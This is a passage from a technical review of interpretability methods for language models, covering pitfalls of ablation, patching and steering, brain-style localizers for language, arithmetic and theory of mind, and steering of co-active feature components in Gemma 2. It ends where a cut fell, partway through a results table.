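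Some language models have a few units whose values are hundreds of times larger than most others and hardly depend on the text. Zeroing one of these units can disrupt the whole model, because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it.

Suppose a layer reads 100 numbers, of which 99 are 1 or −1 and the last is always 100. A common kind of rescaling first divides each number by the square root of the average square, which here is about 10, so the 99 ordinary numbers reach the layer at about 0.1 or −0.1. If an experimenter sets the last number to zero, the divisor falls to about 1, and the ordinary numbers reach the layer about ten times larger than they have ever been. The model may then fail at mathematics, French and everything else, although the number set to zero was constant and carried no information about any text.

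Mean ablation detects this fault, since replacing an activation of 100 with its average of 100 changes nothing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* reports a milder version of it in GPT-2, where average activations were often far from zero. The drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation correlated at only 0.54 in GPT-2, compared with 0.99 or higher in five other models whose averages were close to zero. A random comparison set won't reveal the fault unless it contains similar units, so researchers should match it for typical activation size or repeat the test with the extreme units left alone.

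Replacing weights with their average is different from replacing activations with theirs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) disabled weights by setting them to zero, and got nearly the same effects by setting them to the average of the whole matrix. That average was tiny compared with the weights, so the two methods barely differed, and the result doesn't test whether more realistic replacements would have the same effects.

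### States that no text produces

A replacement value can be normal on its own but abnormal in combination with other values. Suppose two numbers in a layer, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. One text gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first number from the first text into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Each number is within its usual range, but no real text would produce the pair. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual numbers can produce such unnatural combinations for almost any shape of data except a box aligned with the axes.

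They also found that in language models, patching, adding an average difference between two conditions, and replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction all produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

That doesn't make the experiments invalid. If the next layer's weights map the change to zero, that layer's output stays the same, and Grant and colleagues call the change harmless. They call a change "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that natural text doesn't, or alters behaviour that the experimenter doesn't test. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim, because one that cancels out by the final layer is harmless to a claim about the model's answer but could be misleading about a layer in between.

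### Error from the autoencoder

Features come from an autoencoder, so disabling them can introduce a fault that disabling neurons doesn't. An activation x equals the autoencoder's reconstruction x′ plus an error e. Disabling a lobe in the obvious way, by rebuilding the activation without the lobe's features and giving the result to the next layer, also removes e and whatever information it contains.

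Suppose a model scores 80% on a mathematics test, 60% when the autoencoder's complete reconstruction replaces its activations, and 55% when the lobe's features are also removed from the reconstruction. Of the 25 points lost, 20 come from the autoencoder and only 5 from removing the lobe's features. Without the score for the complete reconstruction as a control, a researcher could attribute all 25 points to the lobe. A better method is to subtract only the lobe's contribution from x, which leaves e in place, as in the ablation of the LaTeX feature.

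If the model then does mathematics as well as before, however, the mathematics could be in the error, e. In Ma and colleagues' calculation, the sparsity penalty kept a stock phrase and discarded the content of the solution, so an autoencoder could leave the mathematics in the error. Researchers could test this by disabling only the error and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### Other parts can take over

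Disabling a part can also do too little harm to show what the part does. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, recorded from the part of a mouse's cortex that holds a planned movement in memory. The activity that specified the movement soon returned when they briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, but not when they silenced it in both.

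Silencing only one hemisphere at a time might have suggested that neither was important. Hu and colleagues used the experiment to distinguish between several possibilities: each hemisphere might work alone, both might hold the plan as a backup, or each might depend on the other. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres showed that each can maintain the activity independently, so the activity returned because the intact hemisphere restored it in the silenced one. *Methods matter* describes similar redundancy in eye movements. Permanently losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only temporary problems, while losing both causes lasting ones.

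Language models can also compensate for damage, without any time to recover. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another made up for it during the same run. This was surprising because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with damage.

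Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later components. They defined

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed self-repair on average over a million tokens of the Pile. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better with the head disabled.

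Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling, with no other component taking over the head's work. Suppose that the model divides its final state by S normally and by S′ after the ablation. Then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, a direct effect of 0.5 falls to zero, and S is 2% larger than S′, then the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss by making every other contribution slightly larger. The effect also depends on what replaces the part's output. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank on 100% of tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resampling.

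A model that still does mathematics without its math lobe might have used the lobe when it was intact, with other components compensating after the ablation. Researchers can detect this compensation by holding the outputs of later components at their values from the intact run and comparing the result with an ordinary ablation. They can also look for components whose contributions grow after the ablation and disable those together with the lobe, as Li, Daie and colleagues did with the two brain hemispheres.

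### Steering hard enough to create the effect

The effect of steering can depend on its strength. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15.

Suppose a feature's coefficient is usually about 4 and never exceeds 10 on real text. A unit in a later layer responds only to the part of the coefficient above 12, so it outputs zero on real text. Multiplying the usual coefficient by 15 gives 60, and the unit's output rises to 48. If that unit promotes numerals, the model will start writing numbers. The experimenter will conclude that the feature promotes numbers, although it has never done so outside the experiment.

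Increasing the strength gradually would reveal this, because nothing would happen until the coefficient passed 12. Researchers should record the feature's range on ordinary text and report effects inside and outside that range separately. They should also steer with random directions of the same length for comparison, since a strong enough push in almost any direction can make a model repeat itself or become incoherent. If the behaviour appears only beyond the natural range, steering may still be useful for controlling the model, but it is poor evidence of what the feature normally does.

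### Patching through a dormant pathway

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a chosen direction, a common method in work on features, can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even though patching copies values that the model itself produced, which makes it seem safer than steering.

A model that chooses between "is" and "are" could have two numbers, p and q, in one of its layers. The number p is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but later layers don't use it. The number q is always 0, though a negative value would make later layers choose "is" and a positive value would make them choose "are". The model normally uses other numbers to make the choice.

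Suppose (p, q) is (1, 0) in a sentence with a plural subject and (−1, 0) in one with a singular subject. An experimenter patches from the singular sentence into the plural one along the diagonal direction in which p and q rise together. The patch changes both numbers by the same amount so that p + q matches its value in the singular sentence. The sum has to fall from 1 to −1, so each number falls by 1 and the result is (0, −1). Since q is now negative, the model can switch to "is". The patch has only used p, which has no effect, to set q, which normally never changes, yet the experiment appears to have found where the model stores whether the subject is plural.

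Patching p and q themselves reveals the problem in this example. Patching p alone does nothing, and neither does patching q alone, because q is 0 in both sentences. Patching both numbers completely gives (−1, 0), which also does nothing. It is suspicious when patching a direction changes the output but patching the whole space containing it does not.

Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice, and until recently nobody could check because nobody knew which successful patches were genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting dormant pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each pathway activates only when a later layer's state goes beyond anything the test sentences produce, so the models' normal answers stay the same. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she". For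 each successful intervention, they switched off the planted pathways and checked whether the answer changed back.

They first tried the obvious test, measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying false successes in the pronoun task. The false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

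A test further downstream worked much better. It records the range of each later neuron's activity on natural sentences with the same answer, then repeats the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in most of these cases, but no version of the test was reliable.

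The risk was greatest when an algorithm had optimized the intervention. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swapping the model's position along it produces the desired answers, but the training does not reward using the model's normal mechanism. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task.

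These pathways were artificial, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on individual neurons leaving their range. In one test on unmodified Qwen, about 30% of the "is" or "are" successes did, but that test kept the search away from the directions most likely to contain the real signal. This evidence suggests that simple patching is usually sound in this respect, and that trained directions need the downstream test. It can't rule out pathways that use unnatural combinations of normal-looking activity.

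### Finding a fact and changing it

One way to locate a fact in a model, such as the city where a landmark stands, is to add random noise to the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activation one layer at a time. The layer where this brings back the answer seems to be where the fact is stored, so researchers might expect it to be the best place to change the fact too.

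In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared the results of this method with those of editing the weights of different layers to replace one fact with another. The layer that the method identified was essentially no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The results can differ because restoring an activation shows that it can carry the answer to later layers, while a successful edit shows that a change to the weights can override the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can succeed in a layer that had little to do with the fact before the edit.

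The control is to try the same edit in every layer, not only the one the localization method selected. If the edit works equally well in most layers, its success in the selected layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Similarly, if retraining a math lobe's layer improves a model's algebra, researchers still need to show that retraining other layers would not have worked just as well.

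## Have units chosen by localizers proved necessary for their supposed tasks?

To find the language areas in a volunteer's brain, neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and then strings of made-up words. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so the areas that respond more to the sentences probably process language. Studies of brain damage support this. People with damage confined to these areas have serious difficulty with language, but most can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what other people are thinking. In this case, an area's response is a good guide to what it is necessary for.

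Several research groups have applied the same procedure to language models. They choose the units with a localizer before ablating them, so the experiment fairly tests whether the units that respond to a task are also necessary for it.

### Sentences and made-up words

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the sentences and made-up words that neuroscientists use. There were 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. The researchers recorded the output of every layer and treated each number in it as a unit. A version of Llama 3 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by Welch's t:

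t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average size of the unit's activation on sentences and on made-up words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are both 240. A high t means the unit reliably responds more to sentences.

They then ablated the top-ranked 0.125% to 1% of units and gave the models three sets of language tests. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this three times. Ablating the top 1% lowered the average score from 73 to 45, while ablating random units lowered it only to 71. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, Gemma 2B's score fell from 81% to 52%, which is close to guessing.

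The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral 7B wrote "fool" over and over, and Llama 3.1 8B repeated "of An O".

These results show that the units are necessary, but not that they are necessary for language in particular, because a model that can only repeat "fool" will fail at every task. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that language doesn't separate from other abilities in their models as it does in people. They point out that a language model receives every task as text, so it can't do a sum if it can't read the question. That explanation is reasonable, but the models would also have failed if the ablation had damaged them in some way unrelated to language.

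### Could a few extreme units explain the collapse?

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the localizer may have selected a few units with extreme values, up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Setting such units to zero can disrupt the whole model, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin its performance.

They argue that methods which compare activations tend to find these units because their values are so large. This isn't quite right for Welch's t, because multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 also multiplies its standard deviation by 20, so t stays the same. But setting a unit to zero can remove much more than the difference between conditions. Suppose one unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on made-up words, another averages 100.2 and 100.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a t of about 4.4. Setting them to zero on a sentence removes,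 on average, 1.2 from the first and 100.2 from the second, although only 0.2 of either value distinguishes sentences from made-up words.

The results for individual models could fit either explanation. Ablating 46 units in Gemma 2B lowered its average score from 70 to 45, which could mean a few of them were extreme or the localizer had ranked the most important language units first. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the top 163 units lowered the score by less than two points. The type of unit also matters. A layer's output is the residual stream, so zeroing one of its values also erases what earlier layers added there.

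In a later study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Tuckute and three other researchers tested whether the localizer favoured units with large values. For each of 67 rules of English grammar, they selected the 1% of units that best distinguished paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they made the selection separately on each half of the sentences, between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, depending on the rule. They then split the grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and used the localizer to compare them. If it did favour units with large values, it should have kept selecting the same ones, but only about 1% recurred, the overlap expected by chance.

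This control answers the objection as Hanna and colleagues put it. But it doesn't exclude a unit like the one that averages 100.2 and 100.0, because that small difference is real and disappears when the groups are arbitrary.

The ablations are more informative about that possibility. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Replacing the selected units with their average values, which would barely change a nearly constant unit, also did more harm than doing the same to random units. Extreme units therefore probably don't explain all the harm in this study. But the study concerns units for particular grammatical rules, and the broader set that AlKhamissi and colleagues found could be different.

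### Arithmetic and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed localizers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder. They looked for its counterpart in a model by comparing 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe. They looked for its counterpart using ten stories about false beliefs and ten control stories about outdated photographs or records. In one belief story, a family leaves a game when the score is 3–3 and doesn't know that it later ended 5–3. In one control story, old novels describe a country as rich although a plague has since ruined it.

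They tested the arithmetic units on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with four possible answers each, and the theory of mind units on ToMi, which asks where people in short stories will look for an object. The table gives averages over ten models for each localizer, after ablating 1% of the units:

| Localizer | Test | Intact model | Selected units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
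| Sentences and made-up words | Three language benchmarks | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Hard and easy sums | MATH | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| False beliefs and false photographs | ToMi | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On average, ablating the arithmetic units lowered scores only slightly more than ablating random units, and ablating the theory of mind units lowered them no more than ablating random ones. The results varied widely between models. In the smallest Qwen model, ablating theory of mind units lowered the score by 4 points, compared with 17 for random units. Several intact models scored close to 25% on MATH, the score expected from guessing, so ablation couldn't have lowered their scores much.

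AlKhamissi and colleagues report signs of specialized units for mathematics in three models and for theory of mind in four. They expected that ablating a model's counterpart of the multiple demand network would do more harm on harder problems, and they name Phi-3.5 Mini as one of the models fitting this prediction. But Phi-3.5 Mini lost 14 points on the easiest problems and fewer than 5 on the hardest, which does not match the prediction. Its score had less room to fall on the hardest problems because it was already near chance.

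### A larger test with more controls

Two of the same researchers then took part in a larger test of these localizers. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The researchers set the most responsive 1% of units to zero and compared the harm with that from zeroing a random 1%, drawn 15 times for each model, and from zeroing the 1% that were least active in the localizer task.

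Jamaa and colleagues used three theory of mind tests, based on short stories, longer narratives and conversations between several characters. For mathematics they used MATH and, for the vision-language models only, two tests with images. They also had the model write its answer, whereas the earlier study by AlKhamissi and colleagues counted whichever answer the model assigned the highest probability.

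Ablating the most responsive units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did on any test. On MATH, ablating the least active units lowered scores significantly more than ablating either the most responsive units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also ablated the arithmetic units on the three theory of mind tests, which lowered scores on all three more than ablating the theory of mind units did.

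The lack of a significant difference in the image tests isn't very informative, since they covered only five models. The MATH result is harder to dismiss, because the order was the reverse of what the localizer predicts. It is also puzzling. Setting a unit to zero changes nothing if the unit is already at zero, so the "least active" units must have been active on the MATH problems. They may have ranked last because they responded more to easy sums than to hard ones, not because they were inactive.

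The localizer could be sound despite the cross-task result, because the multiple demand network in people is active in difficult tasks of many kinds, and its counterpart in a model might well matter for difficult questions about beliefs. But in that case, ablating the counterpart should also have harmed mathematics more than ablating random units did, and it did not.

One of the two explanations Jamaa and colleagues offer for their results is that the stimuli were too narrow. They suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic localizer. For theory of mind, they suggest adding a second localizer, with 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions with the pain removed, and keeping only the units that both localizers select.

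The theory of mind localizer uses 20 stories, and more would help. Even if units responded to these stories at random, about 1,310 of the 131,072 units in Llama 3.1 8B would pass a one-sided significance test at the 1% level. The localizer selects 1,310 units, so it would return a full set even if the model had no theory of mind units.

Adding more kinds of arithmetic might not fix the other localizer, because the problem may be the comparison it uses. A unit that adds numbers should be active on both 7 + 15 and 151 + 192, so comparing the two would tend to miss it and instead find units that respond to three-digit numbers. Comparing sums with prompts that contain the same numbers but don't require adding them would be a better way to find units for addition.

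Their second explanation is that they recorded only the output of each layer, while reasoning might depend on activations inside the layers, such as those of MLP neurons. Later work that examined those neurons found more specialization, but it also chose them differently.

### Looking for whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues used circuits to look for a language network, because a circuit must be able to perform a task on its own. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five "formal" tasks, which mostly test grammar and word meaning, with five "functional" ones, which involve reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and one functional task was to name the capital of France.

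For each task, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the answer. They kept the strongest connections as a circuit, and replaced what passed along all the others with activations from a contrasting text, such as "The key on the cabinet". They measured the circuit's success as

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the intact model's score on the task, m₀ is its score when it processes only the contrasting text, and m_C is the score with just the circuit intact. Suppose the score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". If it is 0.8 for the intact model, −0.8 for the contrasting text and 0.56 for the circuit, then F = 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. On average, circuits for the different tasks needed between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections.

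Circuits for the formal tasks overlapped little, whereas they should largely coincide if models had a language network like the brain's. The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for one of each. Much of the overlap came from connections between MLPs that every task used. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for simple arithmetic had no special overlap with the circuit for recognizing which years come after a given year, although both tasks involve numbers.

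The researchers found more of a division when they tested how well one task's circuit could do another task. Circuits for formal tasks had a median F of 0.11 on other formal tasks but only about 0.01 to 0.05 on functional tasks. Circuits for functional tasks had a median of 0.14 on other functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. They consider the scores a better measure of similarity than overlap, because overlap gives minor and vital connections equal weight.

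The separation is real but weak. At an F of 0.11, a circuit for one grammatical task recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. On this evidence, the models had many small, loosely similar circuits rather than a single part for language.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a much clearer division, in six larger models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains, which were language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave each MLP neuron a score:

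score = (activation on version 1 − activation on version 2) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 between the versions and its gradient is 0.2, it scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with a gradient of zero scores zero, even if its activation falls from 10 to 0.

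The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and tested the effect of disabling them on all the other tasks. They never used the task that had supplied the neurons, since that would have been circular. To disable the neurons, they gave them the activations they would have had on the other version of the problem. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Domain that supplied the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
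|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning, so theory of mind remains the weakest case here too.

The method makes some of this selectivity easy to achieve. A neuron that tracks singular and plural nouns will have nearly the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so swapping the two values barely disables it. But in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers also set the neurons to zero. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on the others. In a separate demonstration, they zeroed a larger group of language neurons and asked how a rubber band changes in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but described the physics correctly. Damaging a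 model's language therefore need not ruin every task that it receives as text, although it did in the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons reflect only the subject of the text. Clustering the tasks by their shared neurons reproduced the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts scored at most 0.39. GPT-2, which fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but none between the kinds of reasoning.

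These controls concern the questions more than the answers. The researchers scored neurons at the last token before the answer, and most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number. Some of the neurons for formal reasoning may therefore help the model write numbers but contribute little to calculating them.

The difference from Hanna and colleagues' results may come partly from how many neurons were selected. With the top 0.1% of neurons, the average overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. With the top 5%, the averages were 14.1% and 10.2%, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found. The specialized neurons seem to be a small group at the top of the ranking, and a complete account of a task also includes many neurons that other tasks share.

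### Producing aphasia on purpose

Other researchers have started from the symptoms of aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or head injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model write like one group or the other.

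The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who were retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They added a category for "model scrambles", the loops and stray symbols that damaged models often produce but people don't. Output from the models that could only repeat "fool" or "of An O" would presumably belong in this category. The classifier was right 83% of the time on new transcripts.

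They then gave a model the same request and disabled its attention heads one at a time, ranking the heads by how strongly the classifier recognized the target disorder in the result. Next they disabled heads together, in order of rank, until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%. Finally, they restored every head they could without losing the effect.

The search covered 42 combinations of seven models, two stories and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's and aphasia of any type), and succeeded in 38 of them. Methods that used the text of the transcripts instead of the classifier to find the lesion succeeded in at most 10. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

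The researchers conclude that they can isolate language functions in particular sets of heads and that these functions are "densely entangled". The two conclusions are compatible. If disabling heads A, B, C and D produced broken grammar, and disabling C, D, E and F produced fluent nonsense, each set would have its own effect, but both would include C and D, so neither would be a separate module. The real sets overlapped substantially. The researchers also steered models towards each disorder, using the difference between the average activations on patients' and healthy people's transcripts. These differences had similar directions across disorders.

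This search gives weaker evidence than a localizer would about what the heads normally do. It tries many lesions and keeps one that produces the desired symptoms in a single answer. This shows that damaging these heads can break grammar, but not that they normally handle it. The lesions' effects were also mostly limited to text like the classifier's training data, while steering carried over better to other tasks.

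Researchers disagree about whether such symptoms resemble human aphasia. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced individual patients' errors in a picture-naming task by damaging models that accept images. Damage to early layers stopped the models from answering, damage to middle layers produced words with the wrong meaning, and damage to late layers produced invented words. However, Roll and colleagues (2026) concluded from a broader set of language tests that damaged models do not make the same pattern of errors as patients.

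### How well does response predict necessity?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* scores neurons by multiplying how much each one responds by how much the answer depends on it. A localizer measures only the response. It will find the necessary units if the answer tends to depend most on the units that respond most, which may be true for some tasks and not others.

The study of grammatical rules tested this more directly. If a strong, reliable response were a good sign of necessity, ablation should do the most harm for the rules whose units were most consistent from one set of sentences to another. The researchers found no significant relationship between consistency and harm. The harm also varied greatly between models. Ablating the selected units lowered performance by 21 points in Gemma 3 4B and by less than 1 in a DeepSeek model, although the researchers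 chose the units in the same way in both.

For language, the units that respond most have usually mattered more than random ones, though how much more depends on the model. For arithmetic and theory of mind, units chosen by a localizer have mattered little or no more than random ones. The evidence for the features in the math lobe is even weaker, because Li and colleagues grouped them by co-firing in ordinary documents, without a control condition such as made-up words or easy sums.

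## Have clusters of co-active features been shown to control behaviour?

No published study seems to have ablated or amplified the lobes that Li and colleagues found. Researchers have done both with much smaller groups of co-active features, and some of those groups control what a model writes. The clearest case uses the same model as Li and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, and the same collection of autoencoders.

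### Separating China from its capital

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) prompted the model for one fact at a time. A typical prompt opens with three examples, starting with "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and ends with "The capital city of China is". They call China the concept and "capital city" the relation.

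The researchers recorded features in every layer and kept those that ranked among the five strongest on at least one token. They then linked features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. Finally, they dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. This left separate groups of linked features, which they call components.

Their condition is much stricter than firing in the same block of 256 tokens. In the prompt about China, which has roughly 32 tokens, two features that fire only on "China" have a correlation of 1. If one of them also fires equally strongly on a token in each of the other three country names, the correlation is only about 0.48, and the features are not linked. Features that only share a topic will usually end up in different components.

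To ablate a component, Deng and colleagues set its features to zero and passed the autoencoders' reconstruction on through the model. This also removes whatever the autoencoders failed to capture, but that can't explain the main results, because ablating most components hardly changed the model's predictions. For each prompt, usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. For the capital of China, the most probable next tokens were:

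| Condition | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | Beijing (97%) |
| China component ablated | Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (10%) |
| Capital component ablated | the (12%), China (7%), Beijing (6%), Shanghai (5%) |

Removing the China component made the model name the capital of the wrong country. When the capital component was removed instead, the model's predictions were still about China, but it no longer named a capital.

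The researchers then tried to produce specific wrong answers by replacing components, which meant ablating one and amplifying another. They reworded the question and gave no examples. When they replaced the China component with one for Nigeria, the model gave the capital as Abuja. When they replaced the capital component with one for languages, the most probable answers were "Mandarin" and "Chinese". When they made both replacements, the model answered "English", Nigeria's official language.

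### How often the steering worked

Deng and colleagues repeated this for three kinds of task. One used the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries, and another the translation of 11 English words into Spanish, French and German. The third used eight verbs, for which the model had to give a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalized form or the first letter. The intact model answered every question correctly. The table shows how often steering produced the intended wrong answer:

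| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These figures are somewhat too high. The researchers chose the steering strengths that gave the highest success rates on the same questions, and they extended the lists of acceptable answers after seeing early results. In 12 of the 270 tests that changed the country, the old and new answers were also identical, because France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the answer for Nigeria, Britain and the United States is English.

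These issues make little difference to the country-fact results. Leaving out the 12 tests lowers the success rate by less than a percentage point, and the next lower and higher strengths still gave 87% and 84%. The larger Gemma 2 9B model had similar success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. The translation results were more sensitive to steering strength. Steering to a new word succeeded 75% of the time at the best strength, 51% at the next higher strength and 18% at the one above that.

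The interventions worked best at low strengths, which makes the results more credible. For the country facts, the researchers raised each feature by 10% of its highest recorded value to change the country and by 40% to change the relation. Individual features therefore probably stayed within their natural range, but they may still have been combined in a way that no text produces.

The failures on verbs are more relevant to mathematics than the successes on countries. Steering to the first letter worked 81% of the time and steering to the capitalized form 31%, but steering to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that a component for capital cities or for Spanish can work by promoting a limited set of words. The past tense applies to every verb, so it has no such set, and they think attention heads may handle it instead. Addition is like the past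 tense because the right answer can be any number.

### What co-firing contributed

Deng and colleagues used co-firing to find candidate components and ablation to choose which ones to keep, so they selected components for their effect on behaviour. They ranked the components by the effect of ablating them, and for the country facts they picked those whose ablation changed the answer in the most fitting way. For the other tasks, no single component was enough, so they merged several that seemed relevant.

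The steering tests used new wording, which guards against components that work only on one exact prompt, but they kept the countries and words used to select the components. They show that the chosen components control these answers, but not that a typical group of co-firing features controls anything. A typical group probably doesn't, since ablating most of the components had very little effect.

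The automatic feature descriptions in Neuronpedia would not have led the researchers to the right components. When they looked up the descriptions, most of those for country facts made sense. But no component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, so a search for "Spain" would have missed components that change the model's answers about the country. Some components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland, and the descriptions of some components for translation languages were about programming.

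### Are groups better than single features?

For the country facts, Deng and colleagues also tried steering with only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect. This worked 83% of the time for a new country, 83% for a new relation and 75% for both, which is 10 to 15 points below the full components. They conclude that the model spreads each concept over many features. The difference supports this, but one feature was enough in most cases. A different single feature might have done better, because the feature whose ablation has the largest effect isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

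*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters a chatbot can adopt, gives two good reasons to expect single features to look less important than they are. Several features may share one role, and the model may recompute the same information at a later token. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* measured this kind of redundancy in six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of the six hardly changed the model's predictions, but removing all six substantially changed most predictions.

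Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, also relies on groups of features. It produces a graph of how features in different layers influence one another while the model answers a prompt. According to Deng and colleagues, such a graph can contain hundreds of densely connected features and is hard to interpret until someone groups the features by hand. A demonstration in a public version of the tool changes the language of the model's answer using features that people selected, and Deng and colleagues' automatic method found the same features.

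But the control was poor. Steering from one language to another worked only 27% of the time. The features came from transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. On some prompts, the researchers could ablate nearly all of the most active features without changing the answer. They suspect that some of the relevant information was in the part of the MLP's output that the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

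### Did the ablations spare other abilities?

Deng and colleagues tested this by ablating the components for one task and measuring accuracy on all three. When they tested the ablated task, they left out questions about the exact pair of concept and relation they had ablated. Without ablation, the model would score 100% on all three tasks.

| Components ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
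|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
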